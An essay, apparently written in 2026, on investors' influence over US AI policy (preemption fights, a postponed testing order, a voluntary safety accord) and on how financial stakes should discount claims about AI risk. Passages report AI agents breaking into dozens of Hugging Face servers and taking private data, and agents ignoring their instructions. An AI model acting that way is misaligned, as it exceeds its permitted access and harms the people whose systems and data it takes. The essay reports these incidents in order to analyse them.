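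They also asked a government centre to test frontier models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposed screening synthetic DNA orders. They didn't discuss extinction and justified the research on control mainly by the needs of defence and other high-stakes work. Still, an engineer who wanted to reduce existential risk would ask for some of the same research.

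Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had come to the White House from a think tank, did most of the staff drafting, which is one reason not to treat everything in the plan as the investors' own view. Both camps could find something to support in it. The safety sections placed very little burden on AI companies because they called for agencies to do research and testing, not for developers to stop anything.

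### The fight over state laws

The administration has pushed hardest for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimated that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

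House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill in the spring of 2025, and Sacks supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after Republican governors and populist senators such as Josh Hawley opposed it. Most of their objections were about children, musicians and states' rights, not extinction. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the yearly defence bill failed that autumn.

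Trump then tried to curb state AI laws on his own. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge those laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the legal objection that a president has no power to cancel a state's law. The task force can only sue, and a judge then has to decide.

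Sacks's role is easier to establish here than in most decisions because Trump wrote it into the order. The task force was to consult Sacks's office about which state laws to challenge, and Sacks and Kratsios were to recommend a federal law to replace them. Trump cited the burden of 50 different sets of rules, the race with rival countries, and what he saw as ideological bias in some state laws. He could have given all three reasons even if he thought the existential risk from AI was high.

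The pressure on states seems to have had some effect even without a court ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. After Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law based mostly on notices to the public. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year despite the industry's request for a veto.

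A Utah bill came closer to the dispute over existential risk. Introduced by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a house committee with no votes against it, but it died in the senate.

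Sacks was still the AI czar then, but the letter came from the White House office that deals with states, so it doesn't show who asked for it. It does show that the administration objected to more than the burden on start-ups, because the heaviest duties in Fiefia's bill fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Voters in his district don't seem to have held the bill against him, since he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary that June by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

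### The order that Trump postponed in May

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two months later Trump was about to sign an order on testing frontier models. It would have set up a voluntary framework for the government to look at models before release, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). He called off the signing on 21 May, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

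The news site Semafor reported that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Its unnamed sources said the three succeeded because they could appeal to an "accelerationist crowd" inside the government, which included officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly supported the order.

Politico named the same three men, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). A second report makes the account more credible, though both outlets could have relied on the same sources, and a source who lost the argument might exaggerate the winners' power. Trump said publicly, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," but didn't say who had pointed out those aspects.

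This is probably the best evidence that accelerationists have changed a federal decision. The order was ready and the guests were travelling, so something must have happened late, and the reports are consistent about what it was. Rivalry with China explains the timing less well, because there is no sign in these reports that China did anything new that week.

It is less clear what Sacks and the others gained. The order Trump signed in June also left testing voluntary. Sacks praised it for expressly forbidding a licensing system, but according to Semafor, the May version wouldn't have created one either. He and the others may have won a few weeks' delay and some reassuring words. They may also have prevented stronger oversight that officials were planning to add later, but that is a guess.

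The states kept legislating in the meantime. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #170* that within a week of the postponement, Illinois had passed a bill that combined rules like California's with mandatory outside audits.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the government

In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive took two of Anthropic's models offline. This was much tougher than voluntary review of models before release, and it is hard to reconcile with leaving safety to the companies. It shows that the administration was prepared to restrict an American developer, whatever its officials said about regulation.

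It doesn't show that they had come to share Anthropic's fears. In February, Trump had ordered an end to the government's contracts with the company, according to Goldman (2026), *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. On 1 May the Pentagon agreed to put seven other AI companies' systems on its classified networks. It left Anthropic out because of a dispute over the company's safety restrictions on military use, according to Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.

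The government's treatment of Anthropic is weak evidence about its view of existential risk, because the company's dispute with the Pentagon was about who should decide how soldiers use a model. Someone could side with the Pentagon and still expect AI to escape human control one day, or side with Anthropic for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as a dislike of autonomous weapons.

### The accord of 29 September

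By September, after the summer's break-ins, the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Trump had alleged a "conspiracy" against AI. He then invited the companies to the White House, and on 29 September Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

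Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Sacks and Zuckerberg had been saying nearly the same thing that month. Amodei and Altman also signed, although they wanted more. A text that all of them could accept was bound to contain few requirements.

The accord's terms have since become more demanding. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor "the alignment of models" to keep the models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". A committee of each board should meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance.

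Those words describe what happened at Hugging Face. The government would have no reason to ask for them unless it thought AI could do things people had not told it to do. The accord still sets no penalty for companies that miss a deadline, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving it legal force.

On the day of the accord, Trump also told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, his order said the change was justified because frontier systems had outgrown the old name. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes it as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor reputation. The term was an odd choice for that purpose, because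 researchers use "superintelligence" for the kind of system they most fear losing control of.

### Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who has never worked in the technology industry (AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The force's other leaders are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

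Investors appear to have kept their influence over AI policy despite the choice of an intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, to lead it. The month before he was chosen, Clayton rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. He told CNBC that no American should think it "a good strategy", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Kupor, who leads the force, spent years at Andreessen Horowitz, and AFP reports that Sacks and Huang still advise the president.

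Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. The report would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group will also review the government's system for reporting breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Better reporting would give officials more reliable evidence of how often AI agents ignore their instructions.

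### "Joint guardrails"

Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, he told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details or dates. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, as quoted in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but this didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

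The announcement went against what Sacks had been saying about China, and it came just after an election in which many voters turned against AI. WGCU adds that growing technology outages in the US had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Any of these could have changed his position, though he announced so little that it may not have changed much.

On the same trip he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He set a limit on the economic loss he would accept to reduce the danger. He didn't deny that the danger existed, but he didn't say how large he thought it was.

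### The bills before Congress

The main AI bill in the House now favors a different side than it did in the summer. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In a letter, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, opposed the freeze.

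In July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order that Trump revoked. The bill would bar states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports or risk disclosure.

On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Companies would get a national minimum, but not the single set of rules that Leading the Future spent its money on. In a hypothetical case where federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, it would override a state law that allowed 15 days but not one that required a report within 24 hours. When state and federal laws were very different, someone would still have to decide which protected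 people more.

Trahan's version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That concern comes directly from people who worry about losing control of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Some members of Congress want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

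Neither version is likely to become law without Republican votes. In the new Congress the Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats won at least 259 House seats, so they would need up to 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate.

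Some Republicans want federal rules. One co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to help work out why AI systems malfunction. Fiefia thinks Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He objects most to a long freeze because, he says, "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

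### Influence or agreement?

Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Trump's Florida club. Bloomberg has since reported on his firm's access to the White House, and the White House denied the account. Access is weak evidence of influence. If Trump already wanted fast AI development, he would have welcomed people who agreed with him, and the policy would have been much the same without them.

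Accelerationists' influence is easier to judge when they wanted something that other powerful groups didn't, but others also wanted to refuse a pause. Bessent, who takes a harder line on China than some of his colleagues, argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American labs to stay at the frontier. Clayton reasons similarly, so an administration without venture investors could have reached the same decision.

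Chip exports are a better test, because the investors' allies and the China hawks disagreed about them. While Sacks was czar, the administration loosened Biden's limits on selling AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. But Huang and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also favoured sales, so the looser limits can't be attributed to Sacks alone. In November the department tightened the rules again.

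A week later, Nvidia reinstated Huang after Trump and Vance both pressured its directors. Trump went to unusual lengths for Huang even though his own officials had just restricted Nvidia's sales, so his liking for an executive evidently doesn't guarantee the policy that executive wants.

The investors' main opponents on state laws were other Republicans. The investors lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, then got part of what they wanted from Trump's order five months later. In May 2026 they apparently beat officials who wanted the government to review new models before release. They generally did well when Trump and a few advisers made the decision, and badly when it needed votes. According to the headline of Kahn's article on the May order, much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI.

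Hardly any of these victories required officials to believe that AI poses no existential risk. The orders are based on competition with China, the cost of regulation and complaints about political bias. Vance, Sacks and Trump have each acknowledged in public that AI could be dangerous. The investors' claim that AI can't have aims of its own is almost absent from the official texts, and the Action Plan, which Sacks signed, includes a call for research into how to control AI.

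## How much a financial stake should discount a claim

Huang and most of the venture investors would probably lose money if governments slowed AI down. What they say about the risk could still be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same claim from someone without a stake, just as a home seller's assurance that the roof doesn't leak is weaker evidence than a surveyor's.

### What a motive does to testimony

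Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk from AI is negligible and that it is serious. An expert with no money at stake tells you it is negligible. She would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. The chance that she is right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent.

Now suppose you hear it from an investor instead. He would also say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but because he profits from AI, he would say so 60 per cent of the time even if it were false. The chance that he is right is

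0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

The figures are invented, but the reasoning works with any others. If the investor would call the risk negligible whatever the facts were, your estimate should stay at 50 per cent, because you have learned nothing from him. It would be a mistake to conclude from his reassurance that AI must be dangerous, because a motive can make testimony worthless without making it evidence for the opposite.

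Agreement among several investors is weaker evidence than it seems. Five investors who reached the same opinion independently would raise your estimate that the claim is true from 50 to 88 per cent. But Andreessen, Horowitz and Casado work at one firm and share its profits, so together they count more like one independent opinion than three.

A financial stake is a reason to discount only what readers have to take on trust. Huang put the chance of doomsday at zero without showing a calculation, so readers have only his word for it. Andreessen published his argument that code can't have aims, so readers can find its faults without considering his investments. Sacks's estimate of the American lead over China roughly matched other people's measurements, so his finances hardly matter in that case.

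A published argument still requires some trust, because its author decides which facts to include. A list of false alarms can mislead readers who don't know what the compiler left out, even if every entry is accurate.

### What happens when companies pay for research

The discount depends on how much more often an interested speaker gives false reassurance than a disinterested one. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but researchers have studied similar questions in medicine for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker.

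A ratio of 1.27 sounds small. If 60 per cent of independent studies were favourable, about 76 per cent of sponsored ones would be. But suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies favour 90 per cent of those that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. If sponsored studies also favour 90 per cent of the drugs that work, they have to favour about 62 per cent of the useless ones to reach 76 per cent overall. A favourable independent study would then make it 75 per cent likely that a drug works, and a favourable sponsored study only 59 per cent. (Only the ratio comes from Cochrane.)

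Some of the gap may not come from bias, because companies have good reason to fund studies of drugs they already expect to succeed. The sponsored studies also did as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often than the other studies' did, which suggests that some of the bias enters when people interpret the data. That is worrying for AI risk, where there are no trials of extinction and opinions rest mostly on interpretation.

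Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by companies and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. By contrast, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres. That is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because companies' trials reached positive conclusions in 32 of 40 cases and openly independent ones in 7 of 11. The ratio, about 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results, but there were too few trials to rule out chance.

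### The tobacco reviews

The most extreme result comes from Barnes and Bero, who in 1998 examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the odds of an article concluding "not harmful" were 88 times as high if its author had a link to the tobacco industry. The article's quality, topic, year and peer review status did not predict its conclusion.

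Odds are not the same as probability. If one in ten independent articles had found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 88 gives 88 to 9, or a probability of 91 per cent. The estimate of 88 is imprecise, with a plausible range from 16 to 477, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

It would be wrong to apply that number to Andreessen or Huang. Bero describes how tobacco companies' lawyers chose which projects to fund, helped design them and kept unwelcome results out of print. One company lawyer wrote in 1978 that part of the purpose was to find scientists who could testify as witnesses. The industry could hire people who already agreed with it, so it didn't need to change anyone's mind. It also hid its part in some of the research, whereas Huang's financial interest in selling chips is public. The tobacco study shows how completely money can determine what a group of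 experts appears to think, but it doesn't measure how much money changes one person's opinion.

### Sincere bias

Investors may believe what they say, but *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) shows that sincerity is little protection against bias. In the experiment, 98 business students received the same 27 pages about a road accident and were randomly assigned to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit. Before negotiating, they guessed what a real judge had awarded, which was $30,560, and they earned money or marks for accuracy. Plaintiffs still guessed about $22,000 more, on average, than defendants.

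The students had no reason to lie, since a wrong guess cost them. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people giving more weight to facts that help their own side. Spamann (2024) reports that other researchers repeated the role experiments in 2019, and that half an hour of preparation was enough to produce the effect.

Andreessen says of people who sincerely fear AI, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". He and the students would probably pass the same test, because a polygraph can't detect when people have persuaded themselves.

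This experiment carries over to AI better than the drug trials do, because it concerns judgement rather than measurement, and random assignment prevented the students from choosing the side they already believed in. Investors also have more time than the students to collect reasons for their view, and they won't soon find out whether they are right. But predicting a judge's award differs from forecasting a technology, and someone who might die if he is wrong has a stronger reason to be accurate than a student who could earn a few extra marks.

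The stakes in the experiment were tiny. Billions of dollars may bias people more than course marks do, but a modest salary can bias them too.

Telling people about the bias didn't help. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves. Asking them to write down the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap between the two sides' guesses to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 per cent. As a rough test, a claim probably needs less of a discount if the person making it has set out the best objections to it in terms his opponents would accept. Andreessen's toaster comparison fails this test, while Bostrom's defence of acceleration mostly passes because it includes a long account of how acceleration could go wrong.

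### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with opposite motives can want the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

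The model explains why some regulations pass and whom they end up helping, but not whether Sunday drinking does harm. Andreessen half admits this when he writes that Bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". If the Baptists are right about AI, the sensible response is a law that the Bootleggers can't exploit, rather than no law.

He also stretches the category of Bootlegger to include anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic". One of the links he gives leads to a Stanford report. Alan Jacobs read it and found that researchers already employed by the university had studied AI's possible benefits and dangers, and had reported many benefits and some causes for concern. If being paid is enough to make someone a Bootlegger, Andreessen is one too, since he wrote "Why AI Will Save the World" while earning carried interest on AI companies.

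The campaign against regulation fits the model just as well. Sincere accelerationists make the moral case by pointing to the cures and abundance AI could bring, and companies that would have to pay to comply with the rules provide much of the money.

### The charge against Anthropic

Money can also push people towards alarm. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examines 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Authors with financial ties to the food industry reached conclusions favourable to the drinks in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with 4 of 9 for authors without ties. The other four reviews by authors with ties were unfavourable, and competitors of the sweetener industry had funded all of them.

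Sacks thinks Anthropic's warnings are of this kind. In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI czar, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In a September 2026 post quoted by Asianet Newsable, he told the companies calling for a slowdown to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic" or that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

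Amodei answered the first accusation that month. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense, and that the California law it had supported, SB 53, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million a year. That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it doesn't address Anthropic's larger rivals or companies that hope to grow past the threshold.

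How much Anthropic could gain from regulation depends on what the law requires. Suppose audits and reports cost every large developer $20 million a year, and Anthropic already spends $15 million on the same work. The law would then cost Anthropic an extra $5 million and a rival that does none of this work $20 million. That $15 million advantage is trivial in an industry where companies spend billions on computing power, so SB 53, which mostly requires plans and reports, would do little to help Anthropic capture the market. A rule that kept a rival's model off the market for six months could be worth far more.

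Sacks therefore has a stronger argument when he attacks the coordinated slowdown. Companies that agree to produce less can often charge more, which is why antitrust law forbids such agreements. He also objects to a "regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". If official approval protected a developer from lawsuits, it would be very valuable to the developer whether or not it improved safety. Critics can check whether any bill Anthropic supports includes that protection.

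His complaint about outside evaluators who "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier" is harder to judge. A fixed threshold does catch companies that are well behind. If the leading developer trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, a rival using a fifth as much would still be at twice the FRONTIER Act's limit of 10²⁶. But a slowdown that left such rivals out would let them take the lead. Amodei would therefore want to include them whether he sincerely feared AI or wanted to hold them back, so the demand isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

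A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks of its business in a prospectus, and doing so helps protect it if investors later sue. These warnings are therefore weaker evidence of what its executives believe than warnings they chose to give.

Anthropic's warnings probably deserve about the same discount as Huang's reassurance. With the figures from the first example, Amodei's warning alone would raise your estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 50 to 60 per cent. Huang's reassurance would then lower it to 50 again.

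### Money in safety research

Andreessen says AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". Taken literally, this is fair. Someone who studies a danger for a living might have to find other work if the danger turned out to be negligible, and the students' experiment suggests that a stake of that size is enough to affect judgement. Bero, a critic of industry, expects groups that campaign for public health to emphasise harm, just as companies play it down. Many safety researchers could earn more by helping to build AI, which is a reason to think they are sincere, though they may still be biased.

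Like Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest funders of AI safety research, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. A researcher whose grant comes from a part-owner of Anthropic has a conflict of interest and should disclose it, as medical researchers do. It isn't obvious how the conflict would bias her, but it might be more likely to make her too kind to Anthropic, or too hard on its competitors, than to make her exaggerate the danger from AI in general.

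Sacks says METR, whose staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Asianet Newsable. If he is right, METR had a reason to make OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, look bad. But OpenAI had a reason to play the attack down, and it still acknowledged that its agents had broken into dozens of servers and taken private data. The main facts therefore don't depend on METR's word. METR's account of why the agents did it depends more on the investigators' judgement, so a discount would matter there.

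### Investors who disagree

Courts give special weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, and some investors have made such statements. Hogarth, who had backed dozens of AI start-ups, wrote in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". In June, Christoph Janz of Point Nine replied to Andreessen's essay. He complained that Andreessen psychoanalysed people who worry about AI instead of answering them, and said he would "genuinely LOVE to hear" a compelling counterargument. He also recommended a response by Albert Wenger, a partner at Union Square Ventures.

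An investor's warning can be weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's. The investor in the first example would call the risk serious 40 per cent of the time if it were serious and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. His warning would raise your estimate of a serious risk from 50 to 80 per cent, whereas the expert's would raise it to 90. The investor's warning would be stronger only if his financial stake also made him less likely to raise a false alarm. If he called the risk serious only 2 per cent of the time when it wasn't, his warning would raise your estimate to 95 per cent.

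It matters how much money an investor's warning could cost him. Janz may have risked little. His firm, Point Nine, backs young companies that build products with AI, and many of them could carry on with existing models. He also asked people to take the risk seriously rather than to stop anything. Hogarth went further and asked for a slower AI race, which could have hurt companies he had invested in. But an investor who already owns part of a leading developer might also gain if its competitors slowed down. These few examples can't show what most of the thousands of technology investors privately think.

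An employee who resigns usually gives up more than an investor who writes an essay, which is partly why Coxon's departure from Anthropic attracted so much attention. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested it was "orchestrated". If someone had arranged the departure and rewarded Coxon for it, it would add no weight to his claims. Otherwise, it is good evidence that he meant what he said, though people also give up jobs for beliefs that turn out to be wrong.

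Some sceptics, including Jacobs and the philosophers Thorstad and Gallow, have little or no money at stake, so their opinions need much less of a discount. A reader who wants the strongest case against existential risk should start with people like them. Neither philosopher argues that the risk is zero.

### Which came first, the belief or the investment?

Money can shape opinions, but people also invest in what they already believe in. Andreessen argued in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, that software was "eating the world", and it would be odd if someone with that view had not invested in AI. Spamann describes the same difficulty with lawyers. Those working on real cases overestimate their own side's chances, but they chose which side to work for, so it is hard to tell whether the job produced the opinion.

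If investors believed AI was safe before they invested, the investment didn't cause the belief, and the charge of bias is somewhat weaker. But their optimism is still weak evidence, because people who fear AI are less likely to become AI investors. Suppose 1,000 people consider a career in AI investment, and the 300 who fear the technology do something else. The remaining 700 will all say it is safe, even if money has influenced none of them. The same sorting happens at organisations that study AI risk, which mostly attract people who were worried before they applied.

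Both explanations can be true of the same person. He may choose his side honestly and then, like the students, give too much weight to whatever supports it. In that case his original opinion deserves a fair hearing, but his failure to change it when new evidence arrives is only weak evidence that he is right.

The clearest test of whether a financial stake shapes people's opinions would be to watch what they say when the stake changes. Sacks sold his holdings in several large AI companies in 2025. If money had been driving his opinion, he should then have become more willing to worry, but in June 2026 he called the alarm almost a moral panic. That is some evidence that money wasn't driving his opinion, though he had kept his place at Craft and still stood to gain from its AI start-ups.
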